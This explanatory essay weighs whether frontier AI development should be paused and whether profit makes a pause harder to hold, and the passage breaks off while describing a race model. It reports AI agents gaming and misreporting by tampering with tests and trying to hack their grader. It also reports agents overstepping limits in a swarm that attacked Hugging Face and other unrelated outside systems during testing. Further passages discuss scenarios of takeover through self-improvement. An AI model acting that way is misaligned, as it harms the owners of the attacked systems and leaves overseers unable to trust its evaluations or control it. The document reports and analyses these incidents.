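# Whether AI development should be paused, and whether profit makes a pause harder to hold as danger nears

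## What an AI pause is, and the argument that profit undermines it

An AI pause is a temporary stop to training or improving the most capable AI systems, though research on making them safe may continue. The idea has been in public debate since March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter asking for one. In 2026, executives and researchers at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, began asking for a slower pace, or at least for the means to stop, while both companies prepared to sell shares to the public. No pause covering all the leading companies has happened.

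People disagree about whether pausing AI development would help and whether a pause could last. Those who doubt it could last argue that the closer AI systems come to being dangerous, the more a company or country stands to gain by continuing to develop them.

### How companies build frontier systems, and where the risk might change

A frontier developer is a company that builds AI systems at or near the highest capability reached so far. It first trains a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, to predict the next piece of text across a huge collection of writing and code. It then trains the network on tasks such as answering questions or repairing software, adjusting the numbers to make behaviour that scores well more likely. Staff test the result, release it or keep it for internal use, and begin on a successor. Many current systems work as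 agents, which pursue a goal for hours, running programs and looking things up, without a person approving each step.

An AI system's behaviour comes from training rather than from code that programmers write line by line. Training rewards whatever scores well, which can differ from what the developers wanted. For example, a system rewarded for passing tests may learn to tamper with the tests. This kind of failure, in which an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend, is called misalignment.

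AI systems now do much of the work of developing AI. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark reported that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had in 2021–2025, most of it written by Claude, though they added that counting lines of code almost certainly overstates the real gain. Fortune (2026) reported that by September OpenAI's agents were producing more than three days of research output for every day its human researchers worked. This trend leads to what Favaro and Clark call recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor unaided. They wrote in June that nobody had reached that point. Three months later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that it was starting to happen across the industry.

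Risk does not necessarily rise smoothly with capability. A system that cheats on its tests is a nuisance if it cannot break into computers, but much more dangerous if it can break into almost any of them. Self-improvement could make this worse. Favaro and Clark warn that the rare misalignment in today's models could compound as models build their successors, becoming more frequent and less understood until people lose control. Human review might not keep up, since Anthropic already finds that its staff review code more slowly than Claude writes it. The danger threshold is the capability level above which known safety methods no longer keep a system's risk acceptable.

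The Internet Governance Project (2026), a policy research group, disputes that self-improvement will produce an autonomous, all-powerful system. Favaro and Clark themselves describe a future in which progress flattens out, though they think this unlikely. But the idea of a threshold does not depend on self-improvement. A system able to disable hospitals or power grids would cross the threshold if its developer could not reliably prevent it from doing so, however people had built it. The bigger problem is that nobody knows where the threshold is, and a pause meant to begin there needs a measurement to trigger it.

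### Pause, moratorium, pacing and ban

A pause temporarily stops the training and improvement of AI models. Existing products stay on sale and safety research continues. The limits need careful definition because safety researchers also need to run and modify powerful models. One company can pause alone, or several can agree to pause together. A moratorium is a pause that a law or treaty imposes on everyone it covers.

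Pacing means slowing how fast capabilities improve without stopping. A conditional pause begins only when a stated test result or event occurs, and until then development can run at full speed. OpenAI has asked governments for roughly this kind of rule, with "shared safety bars" for when and how development should slow or stop. The company also came close to a conditional pause of its own in August 2026, when, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), it paused some model work after finding that an upcoming model, Astra, posed potentially critical cybersecurity risks. Unlike these, a permanent ban has no end date and no condition that would lift it.

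Real proposals do not always fit these categories neatly, as three of them show.

### The 2023 letter

*Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter published by the Future of Life Institute in March 2023, called on all AI labs to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that month. The letter said the pause should be "public and verifiable" and include all key actors. If the labs did not act quickly, governments should "step in and institute a moratorium". By early May, the institute had counted 27,565 signatures, including those of the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and of Elon Musk.

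The signatories asked for a pause, with a moratorium as the fallback. They wanted the pause to start at once, without waiting for any condition to be met, and they wanted work to continue on making existing systems safer and more accurate. It is less clear when the pause would have ended. Six months was the minimum, and the labs were to spend the time writing safety protocols that would make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", a standard nobody could have promised to meet by that autumn. Read strictly, the text supports a pause much longer than six months. Fortune (2023) noted at the time that the signatories wanted verification but did not explain how it would work.

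The labs kept going, and the organisers conceded in the Future of Life Institute's *Statement* (2026) that the letter "was not heeded." Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. He said his company was not then training GPT-5, which it released in August 2025. Bill Gates declined to sign because he did not think asking one group to pause would solve the problem. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for years that AI could cause human extinction, thought the letter asked for far too little. He wanted an indefinite stop, which is much nearer to a ban.

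### June 2026: an option to stop

In Anthropic's June post, *When AI builds itself*, Favaro and Clark wrote that the world would benefit from having "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development. They expected Anthropic to use that option if other developers at or near the frontier did the same and everyone could verify it. Some coverage went further and treated the post as a call for a pause. Fortune (2026) wrote that the company had taken the time "to advocate for a pause", though only if several labs in several countries stopped together.

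A coordinated pause would be hard to achieve. Several well-resourced labs, in more than one country, would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would have to be able to check on the others. Favaro and Clark pointed out that a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo. They wrote that one lab could pause alone immediately, but that this would accomplish much less because it would mainly change which lab was in front.

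The post does not quite describe a conditional pause either, because Favaro and Clark did not commit to a trigger. They wrote that a credible plan would still have to specify what starts a pause, what lifts it and who adjudicates. They made Anthropic's own conduct conditional only on what its rivals do. *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) gave the post a trigger by presenting it as a request that labs prepare for a coordinated slowdown if models begin building their own successors.

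OpenAI had published a different position a day earlier, on 3 June, in *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), a plan for US federal rules. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development* (2026), OpenAI held that democratic governments, not private companies acting alone, must ultimately determine the rules, and that no single lab, company or interest group should decide the pace of AI innovation. MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, quoted the company as wanting those choices made "through democratic processes".

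Five days later, OpenAI's leaders moved somewhat closer to Anthropic's position. Altman and Pachocki (2026), the latter OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in *Built for broad benefit* for an international organisation that could coordinate action, "including slowing frontier development when needed", because the incentives of commercial and national competition are "hard to escape". They also named building an automated AI researcher as one of OpenAI's three main goals, and expected that AI systems might be doing a significant fraction of the company's research by March 2028. The two companies disagreed about who should decide on a slowdown, but neither was offering to stop by itself.

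### The Hugging Face incident

In the summer of 2026, a swarm of AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. By Amodei's account, the agents attacked targets that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and tried to hack into the grader evaluating them. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but the incident changed opinion because the misalignment had reached other people's computers and it was easy to imagine a stronger system behaving the same way. Amodei worried that within six to twelve months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked machines. He said similar but less severe incidents had happened at other companies, including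 his own. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman said the OpenAI incident was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and that it had forced the company to pause its own model training.

It is debatable how much the incident reveals about what AI systems are inclined to do. *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, a blog post by a writer who initially advocated a pause, includes a dissent from a commenter who compares such tests to locking a drinker in a liquor store. The commenter says the same models don't behave this way in ordinary work, even when they are unsupervised and working on hard problems. That may well be right, and it bears on how deep the misalignment goes, but it is less reassuring to whoever runs the systems under attack.

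Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that, by the end of July, employees of those companies were asking Washington to help build a plan for a slowdown. Leo Gao of OpenAI, one of the signatories, compared the coming acceleration to a runaway nuclear chain reaction.

### September 2026: pacing

Amodei adopted the workers' phrase, "pacing the frontier", but distinguished it from a pause, writing that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Under pacing, companies take adequate time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators confirm that they have done so. His plan begins with evaluators working inside each company and ends with agreements between governments. He still thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about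 the dangers from them. The same month, Pachocki called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules.

This proposal fits its category well because training continues and capabilities keep improving, but more slowly. For a sense of scale, The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reported on 1 December that, under a later measure, Anthropic would wait 14 days before using new frontier models to improve future AI, and that the delay could grow over time.

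Between 2023 and late 2026, as AI systems became far more capable, the main request changed from a stop, to an option to stop, to slower progress. The people asking also changed, from mostly outsiders to the heads of the AI companies, and Amodei backed his request with a commitment that Anthropic would carry out alone. The sequence therefore proves little by itself, but it is roughly what one would expect if pauses get harder to ask for as the stakes rise.

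### The argument in three premises

The argument runs as follows.

1. The reward for continuing rises near the danger threshold.
2. Actors with high risk tolerance continue when others stop.
3. Firms that want restraint need government help and may not get it.

So a pause is hardest to hold when it matters most.

Anthropic's own post contains a version of premise 1. Favaro and Clark call the incentive to defect quietly "enormous", because whoever continues while others pause could take the lead. Defection means continuing, openly or in secret, while others keep to an agreed pause. Money is a large part of the reward, and The Philadelphia Inquirer said Anthropic could be worth nearly a trillion dollars at its stock market debut. But a government or an ambitious individual might want the lead for other reasons. *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, by antra, a pseudonymous contributor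 to the group Anima Labs, adds that AI is useful even when its owner uses it covertly, whereas a weapon of mass destruction is of little use unless others know about it. Antra guesses, without modelling it, that rules against training new systems would hold for three or four years at most before somebody defected.

Premise 2 depends on risk tolerance, the chance of catastrophe an actor will accept in return for the gains of continuing development. A pause among five companies fails if one of them breaks it, so the highest risk tolerance among them matters more than the average. Favaro and Clark also fear that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe by letting the least cautious developers catch up.

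As for premise 3, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) described AI executives and researchers who increasingly believe they cannot safely slow the race on their own and are urging governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose restraint. Part of the difficulty is legal, because competition law can forbid rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce. Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination would need government support. A government may refuse, for example because it suspects that the companies asking for limits would profit from them.

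The conclusion does not follow from premise 1 alone, because danger rises near the threshold as well as reward. Suppose three firms would accept a 1%, a 6% and a 20% chance of catastrophe for the gains of continuing, and all three put the actual chance at 10%. Two stop and one carries on. Now suppose the gains grow until each firm will accept twice the risk, or 2%, 12% and 40%. Only the most cautious firm still stops. But if the firms' estimate of the danger has also risen from 10% to 50%, all of them stop, and the pause has become easier to hold. The argument holds only if the reward keeps pace with the danger for at least one firm that is able to continue, or if such a firm does not believe the estimate. A company that puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a thousand will carry on without considering itself reckless.

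Whether a pause would be good is a separate question from whether it would last. Amodei objected to the 2023 proposal because he saw nothing worth doing with the extra time, and that objection would stand even if every lab had complied with the pause. Much of antra's case is about whether a pause would last, and that part would lose most of its force if someone found a reliable way to detect secret training. Whether a pause lasts can also affect whether it is good, because a pause that careful firms keep and a careless one breaks could be worse than no pause.

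## Whether a pause would reduce the danger

A pause would be a mistake if it made nobody safer, even if every company kept to it. The case for pausing rests on three premises: catastrophe, meaning human extinction or people permanently losing control to AI systems, is likely enough to justify sacrifices to avoid it; extra time would make AI safer; and there is no way to gain that time with smaller sacrifices. The second premise matters most, because a pause during which nobody learns anything only delays the danger.

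### How likely a catastrophe has to be

Nobody can measure the chance of an AI catastrophe, and guesses cover very wide ranges. In *We're Not Ready* (2023), Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, put the risk of a world run by misaligned AI at between 10% and 90% if people developed sufficiently advanced AI soon, on roughly the path they were on. He disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI. A sceptical commenter on the post compared such warnings to announcing, without any telescope data, that an asteroid will wipe out humanity within twelve months, and then asking for 2% of global GDP to prepare.

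Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, had a more technical reason for doubt. In *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), she argued that developers have far more control over a neural network than parents have over a child, because they can read and change every number inside it. She thought that if a system were secretly planning murder, training would almost surely make such planning less likely, because it would not improve the system's score. She considered GPT-4 already well aligned.

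That argument looks weaker for the agents of 2026 than it did for the chatbots of 2023. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents tried to hack into their grader, which can earn a better score, and training won't reliably remove a habit that it rewards. The incident is weak evidence about the odds of extinction, but it is evidence against the idea that training fixes the problem on its own.

The premise doesn't need a high estimate of the risk. In 2026 Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing for himself, gave a qualified defence of what he calls capability restraint, which covers pauses, pacing and regulation. He pointed out that some critics accept that there are realistic futures where people survive only by slowing down. If those critics still reject any slowdown, they have no plan for those futures. He also criticised some advocates on his own side for talking as though a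 risk of 1% or less would justify a pause, without asking how fast the risk would fall during it.

### What researchers would do with the time

Belrose's main objection was that a pause would slow safety research as well. Engineers rarely get a complicated system right at the first attempt. They build it, see what goes wrong and fix it. A pause would interrupt that process by leaving researchers with models they can already mostly control. As evidence, she pointed to the years before 2020, when alignment researchers had nothing resembling a general intelligence to study and, in her view, produced theory that was of little use and sometimes misleading.

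Amodei objected to the 2023 proposal on similar grounds, comparing the study of that year's models to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Tom Davidson, who has studied whether AI could cause explosive economic growth, also thinks a pause just after GPT-4 would have achieved almost nothing useful. Karnofsky disagreed at the time. He thought researchers could already learn a huge amount from existing models, and that catastrophic risks from only modestly bigger ones were hard to rule out.

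Whoever was right about 2023, the objection is much weaker now. Researchers who paused today would have agents to study that cheat, deceive and break into computers, and Amodei calls the current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". He believes that if companies had an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, and spent it on alignment, they could greatly reduce the risk. But this is the judgment of one well-placed person who runs an AI company. Nobody has measured how much risk a year of alignment research removes, and a method that works on current models might fail on their successors.

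How much a pause would help also depends on who does the research. Carlsmith observes that human alignment researchers are scarce and slow, so a short pause would achieve far more if AI systems did most of the work. The rules would then have to leave those systems enough computing power, which makes such a pause harder to define than a complete shutdown. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want to use the time instead to enhance human intelligence until people are clever enough to solve alignment. Carlsmith expects the biological versions of that plan to take more than a decade, and he doubts that a pause would hold that long.

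Belrose also feared that ending a pause could cause a sudden jump in capability, with little chance to notice problems and fix them. If companies stopped training larger models while chips kept improving, they could use all the improvement at once when the limits ended. She assumed that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two and a half years, so it would grow 16-fold in ten years and 256-fold in twenty.

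On her figures, the jump would be small after a short pause, at about 15% after six months, but would reach about 74% after two years. Training methods are a bigger worry because they improve faster. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves roughly every eight months, so it would fall by a factor of eight over two years. Better chips would raise the combined gain to a factor of about fourteen. Research on methods would probably slow during a pause, as Carlsmith expects, but a rule that limited only the size of training runs would not prevent most of this build-up.

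A commenter replied to Belrose that nobody is proposing to stop and then remove every limit at once, but Belrose doubted that governments would manage a careful phase-out. Carlsmith wants checks at each new level of capability instead of one long stop followed by unrestricted development. Karnofsky's ideal pause would also end in small steps, with a new pause before each further step that carried more than a negligible risk. Either arrangement would avoid most of the jump that would follow from lifting every limit at once, if governments kept it going.

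### Systems in use and systems nobody has trained yet

A pause acts on only the second of two dangers. The first comes from systems that already exist. People can use them to attack computers or help make a biological weapon, and the systems can misbehave on their own. This creates a chance of catastrophe every year the systems are in use. The second danger comes from training a stronger system, which might turn out to be uncontrollable, and people run that risk once for each step up in capability. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) calls the first state risk and the second transition risk.

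Existing products stay on sale during a pause, so only the second danger stops. The first continues and may grow, because criminals get better at using the tools and thieves may steal a model and improve it without retraining it from scratch, a possibility that worried Karnofsky. Defences improve too, but perhaps not as fast.

Delay can add risk if a stronger system would have been safe enough and would have helped with the dangers people already face. Suppose that existing systems carry a 0.3% chance of catastrophe each year, and a safe successor would reduce this to 0.1%. Training the successor now carries a 5% chance of catastrophe, which a year of research would lower to 4%. Waiting a year adds 0.2 percentage points of risk from existing systems and removes one point from training, so the pause makes people safer. If existing systems instead carried a 2% chance each year, because they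 had made engineered pandemics easy, waiting would add 1.9 points and remove the same one point, so the pause would make people less safe.

These numbers are all invented, and the second case depends on the successor being good at defense. Carlsmith finds it plausible that the years after the arrival of a safe superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, would still be dangerous. If a stronger system would leave the world no safer, a pause would not delay any protection. He does think AI could greatly raise the risk of biological catastrophe by spreading the relevant skills, which he notes is a reason to pause earlier, before such systems are widely used.

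Halting releases while training continues limits the use of new systems but lets companies go on building stronger ones in private. A commenter on Grace (2026), *AI pause the case for ASAP*, called this "in many ways worse than useless". Another thought it would barely reduce the incentive to develop new models but would greatly reduce outside scrutiny of them.

### What waiting would cost

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that AI development is better compared to a dangerous operation for severe heart disease than to Russian roulette. The patient may die during the operation but will die without it, and waiting for a better surgeon has its own risks. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks a superintelligence that people could control might cure most of what kills them.

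During a pause, doctors and scientists could keep using the AI systems they already have. Narrower systems might also deliver some of the gains without the general abilities that make a system hard to control, though Carlsmith suspects that relying on them would give up more than advocates of this approach hope. A pause would delay the benefits that only stronger general systems could provide, and nobody knows how large those benefits are.

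The second drawback is geopolitical. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes companies can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

The first of those reasons counts strongly against a pause that only democracies keep, but much less against one that China also keeps. Carlsmith warns, though, that even a shared pause could shrink the leading country's lead, for example by giving others time to catch up. He thinks people who worry about AI safety have been too quick to dismiss this risk. Amodei's plan to slow down would also let rivals catch up, though to a lesser degree, and he wants to combine it with export controls and talks with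 China.

Carlsmith worries most that a pause could concentrate power. He sees little risk of this within one country, because a regulator can approve AI systems without owning any, just as the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft without building them. But there is no neutral body that both the United States and China would trust with their most valuable technical secrets, so an international pause could push all development into a single project or depend on one country's military dominance. Belrose thinks that a world government strong enough to enforce a global pause would make permanent tyranny more likely, and that this alone would make the pause a bad idea.

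The pause that governments adopt might also differ a lot from the one advocates want. Karnofsky wrote that if everyone shared his views, the world would pause general improvements in AI, including work on better training methods and production of more chips for large training runs. He was much less sure about a partial pause. Researchers might move to countries that had not joined, or, if a law banned only large training runs, companies might keep improving existing models and buying chips. If the rules relied on companies' honesty, the people most worried about AI might stop developing it while the least worried continued.

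Still, he thought a US law banning training runs larger than any so far would probably be good if it had broad public support and was meant to last until scientists could put convincing bounds on the risk. He thought so even if enforcement was weak at first and no other country had joined, because the law would show how seriously the United States took the threat. He expected a pause by executive order to do harm if the next president was likely to reverse it, enforcement was patchy, and work on chips and methods continued. He had low confidence in both views.

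The third premise is that nothing less drastic than a pause would be enough. Karnofsky proposed conditional pauses as a compromise, hoping that people who thought the danger remote could still agree to stop if certain evidence appeared. He also insisted that companies' own policies of this kind would not be enough without regulation. A company with a lead can slow down by itself, but Carlsmith notes that it gains only as much time as its lead allows, which may be very little in a close race. Amodei's pacing is less drastic than a stop, but it would help little if AI still improved faster than safety research.

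### Pausing early or pausing late

An early pause gives up less, since weaker models are less useful, and it leaves more room for mistakes and more time to react if something goes wrong. But a late pause gives researchers better models to study and better AI assistants.

Katja Grace, who wants a pause as soon as possible, doubts that anyone could stop at exactly the right moment. Setting up a pause takes time, and AI would keep getting more dangerous in the meantime. She also thinks that pausing once would make it easier to pause again, because governments would already have the machinery and the public would have seen that institutions can control technology. A common opposing worry is that people have only so much willingness to pause and should not use it up too soon. Davidson has usually thought of the problem that way. He hesitates to say "pause now" because he suspects another policy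 might work much better, but he would still prefer a world close to an international pause to the present one.

Commenters on Grace's post weren't sure that practice helps. One wondered whether the fights over Covid-19 lockdowns had left countries less ready for the next pandemic. Another gave about even odds that an early pause would make a later one less likely, since China might catch up and critics could say, probably rightly, that the pause had done little to reduce immediate risk. No good precedent settles this, and much would depend on whether the first pause produced visible results.

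In a 2025 online exchange, the AI safety researcher Thomas Kwa argued for delaying a pause. He thought AI would speed up research considerably before it became very dangerous, leaving a period when it could help with safety at tolerable risk. Someone replied that the harmlessness of today's models is little evidence about a model able to double the speed of the research that matters. Kwa answered that models were improving at mathematics and software faster than they were becoming misaligned or capable of covert sabotage. He concluded that they would be seriously dangerous by the time research had doubled in speed only if misalignment and the ability to sabotage covertly both jumped suddenly. He said he would change his mind if AI's judgment about which research to pursue stopped improving while misalignment became more frequent or more egregious. Someone else worried that creativity and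 misalignment might emerge together.

The Hugging Face incident came after that exchange and was arguably more egregious than what researchers had been seeing, which would meet half of Kwa's condition. The other half has not been met, as far as anyone can tell, because AI is doing more and more of the research at the leading companies.

Bostrom also favours a late pause, and sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He recommends getting quickly to artificial general intelligence, a system roughly as capable as people across the board, and then pausing before its full release. He expects safety research to go fastest at that point, because researchers could examine the real system and use it to help them. He assumes this research would progress very rapidly for a few weeks or months, then still fast for about a year, with diminishing returns after that.

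The weak point in Bostrom's model is its assumption that any catastrophe would happen at launch, so that a developer can hold a finished system in the laboratory at no extra risk. But OpenAI was only testing the agents that attacked Hugging Face. If a dangerous system can get out during testing, the months just before release are dangerous too, and those are the months when Bostrom's plan would have researchers probing the system most intensively. That makes the margin Grace wants look more valuable, especially now that today's models are worth studying.

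### A break-even sum

A simple calculation shows how much a one-year pause would have to reduce the risk of catastrophe to make up for the delay. Suppose that advanced AI would be worth 100 units if it arrived safely today and zero if it caused a catastrophe, and that the chance of catastrophe is 10%. Going ahead now is then worth 90 units on average. If people discount future benefits by 2% per year, safe AI a year from now is worth 100 ÷ 1.02, or about 98 units. To break even, the pause has to raise the chance of success to 90 ÷ 98, or about 91.8%, which means cutting the chance of catastrophe by about 1.8 percentage points, to 8.2%.

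To be worthwhile, a year's delay must reduce the chance of catastrophe by at least the annual discount rate multiplied by the present chance that things go well. With a 2% discount rate and a 50% chance of catastrophe, the required reduction is only one percentage point, since there is less to lose by waiting. If the chance of catastrophe is 1%, the required reduction is almost two points, which is more than the entire risk, so waiting cannot be worthwhile.

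The same calculation also gives the length of the pause. Suppose research removes a fifth of the remaining risk each year. If the risk starts at 10%, the pause is worth holding for one year, which lowers the risk to 8%, but not for a second, which would lower it to 6.4%. If the risk starts at 50%, the pause is worth continuing for eight years.

The calculation leaves out the value of the world people already have, which extinction would destroy along with the benefits of AI. If that world is worth as much as the benefits, the cut in risk needed falls by half, to 0.9 points. Other omissions make delay look better than it is. The calculation leaves out the yearly hazard from systems already in use and the chance that a temporary pause becomes permanent. It also assumes that everyone waits, but a firm that pauses alone may only change who launches first. Finally, it should count only the extra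 safety that comes from waiting, since companies would do some of the same research without a pause.

The result depends heavily on the discount rate, which Carlsmith replaces with the risks people run while they wait. About 0.75% of the world's population dies each year, and he puts the risk of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI at about 0.1% a year. On those figures, a year's delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk from misalignment by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks this would be quite easy for the first few years, though perhaps not for decades. He also places a lot of weight on future generations.

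Bostrom's model favors less waiting partly because it assumes a higher death rate. He assumes the average person has forty more years to live, which his model treats as a 2.5% chance of dying each year. In the calculation above, that rate would call for a cut of about 2.3 points. It also implies around 200 million deaths a year worldwide, but the 170,000 deaths a day that he cites come to about 62 million a year. The average person does have decades left, but most deaths among people now alive will come late in that period, so the model overstates how many people would die during a pause of two or three years. Carlsmith also thinks Bostrom's figure is too high.

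### What Jones and Bostrom found

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023, published in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asked how large a one-off risk of extinction a society should accept for AI that raises economic growth from 2% to 10% a year. The answer depends on how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer, which economists measure with a number called γ (gamma). When γ is 1, every doubling of income adds the same amount to wellbeing, but when it is 2 or more, wellbeing cannot rise above a fixed limit, however high income goes.

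| γ | Highest acceptable risk if AI only raises growth | Highest acceptable risk if AI also halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

Even unlimited wealth would raise the first figure in the middle row only to about 7%. Longer lives make much more difference, because extra years of life don't lose value the way extra dollars do. Giving future generations more weight pushes the acceptable risk towards zero if AI brings only wealth, but can raise it above 90% if AI also halves the death rate, because those future people would live longer too.

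These figures are about whether to use AI at all, and Jones says he left out the possibility that waiting could make it safer. Houlden (2024) extended *The AI Dilemma* by adding pauses to its model. A correction in August 2025 fixed an error in the code, and the new results included some cases where pausing was the best choice.

Bostrom's simplest model leaves out the option of waiting. It compares forty more years of life without superintelligence with about 1,400 if superintelligence succeeds and keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. On those figures, launching it lengthens the average life unless the chance that it kills everyone is above 97%. If success added only twenty years, the limit would be 33%. When he lets safety improve over time, the best delay is usually less than ten years. It is short when safety improves very fast, because the risk soon falls, and when safety improves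 very slowly, because waiting achieves little. It is longest at rates in between. If the risk is extremely high and hardly falls at all, the best choice is never to launch.

Both models can justify large gambles, mostly because AI might greatly lengthen people's lives. For someone who expects AI mainly to make them richer, Jones's figures imply that they should accept far less risk, and Bostrom's case for hurrying would be much weaker.

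Bostrom also counts only the interests of people alive today, an omission that Carlsmith calls morally glaring. Bostrom left future generations to later work, and notes that he showed in 2003 that even very long delays could be best for them if the delays reduced existential risk. He reasons that the old and the sick should want AI sooner, since they have less time to wait. Häggström, who is 58, writes in *Full speed ahead* that he finds the case for acceleration in Bostrom's paper abhorrent and is more worried that AI will kill him before he reaches 65. Bostrom says his results do not imply any particular policy.

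Bostrom's last model allows for tests. Nobody knows at first how dangerous the new system is, and researchers test it again each time safety work has cut the risk by a fifth. The best policy is then to launch soon if the system keeps passing and to keep working on safety if it keeps failing. This is close to a conditional pause, and it can do better than any fixed delay. However, the tests in the model can identify a terrible system but can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. Bostrom adds that they are useful only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

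## Why the reward for continuing may grow as danger nears

A delay that is good for the world can still be bad for a company. The company loses sales, may lose its place to a rival and must still pay for computing power it has ordered, while most of the harm the delay prevents would have fallen on other people. That would make a pause hard to hold in any year. Premise 1 is the further claim that the reward for continuing rises as AI systems approach the danger threshold. People usually give four reasons why it might, but only some depend on how close the danger is.

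### What a company gains by carrying on

More capable systems earn more, and investors pay for the earnings they expect. OpenAI was valued at $852 billion in March 2026 and Anthropic at $965 billion in May (NPR, *AI giant Anthropic prepares to sell stock to the public*). In November Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83 each, above its proposed range. That price valued the company at roughly $1.5 trillion (Inquisitr, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion*), and the sale raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*). The shares opened at $111.50, which briefly made Anthropic worth more than $2 trillion (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*), and closed just over $97 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). The closing price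 implies a value of about $1.75 trillion, about 80% more than in May.

Those six months included the Hugging Face incident, and investors bought the shares even though Anthropic itself had warned them of the danger. In its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, the company wrote that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, noted that threats to the business took up about 94 of the filing's roughly 300 pages, and that Amodei puts the chance of AI destroying humanity at between 10% and 25%.

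So the reward grew while AI was becoming more dangerous, but this doesn't show that it grew because the danger was near. Revenue should rise with capability at every stage. It might even fall close to the threshold, since a company can't earn much from a model it is afraid to release.

The company can still use such a model to build the next one, so a lead may compound. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, assumed in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) that research becomes ten times as fast, for the same computing power, between the first AI that automates machine-learning engineering and the first that surpasses human scientists in every field. On his numbers, a company working at full speed makes the first half of that progress in about 15 months and the second half in about three. Being one month behind a rival therefore means a capability gap that is,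 on average, about five times as large in the second half as in the first.

Anthropic seems to see its position similarly. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) summarised the company's core business plan as "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement, and wrote that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. The Straits Times (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’*, also described the company as needing to keep releasing models to stay competitive, with unclear returns on its safety spending.

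The reward for continuing rises near the danger threshold if self-improvement is what makes systems dangerous. If systems can disable power grids well before they can do AI research, they will cross the threshold before a developer's lead starts to compound. A lead also stops compounding if rivals can copy or steal the work behind it.

Companies' spending commitments are a weaker reason than they look. Mowshowitz put Anthropic's commitments to pay for computing power at roughly $800 billion and its cash at $131 billion. The proceeds of the share sale bring the cash to about $212 billion, a little over a quarter of the commitments. The rest has to come from customers or new investors, so the company needs to grow a great deal.

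A pause would not bring back money already spent, so that money is no reason to continue. The money the company still owes is a reason, but during a pause it could keep selling its existing products and use its research computers to serve more customers. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. The money owed might therefore make a short pause awkward and a long one very expensive. The amount grows whenever the company signs another contract, regardless of how near the danger is.

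The fourth reason is that a company bears only part of the harm it risks. Shareholders can lose no more than their shares are worth. If a catastrophe did $100 trillion of damage, a company worth $1.75 trillion would bear less than 2% of it. Insurance may not pay for the rest. Nolan reported that Anthropic conceded in its prospectus that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

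That percentage stays about the same as danger nears. If the chance of the $100 trillion catastrophe rises from 1% to 10%, the expected damage to everyone else rises from about $1 trillion to nearly $10 trillion, and the company's own expected loss also rises tenfold, from $17.5 billion to $175 billion. The company still cares far too little about the danger, but it has more reason to stop than before.

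Of the four, only the compounding lead clearly grows because a threshold is close, and even that depends on where the threshold lies. The other three can make a pause hard to hold without making it harder as danger nears.

### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models how careful rival teams would be if caution slowed them down. Each team has a capability between 0 and a maximum, μ (mu), and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. If it doesn't, the result is a disaster for everyone.

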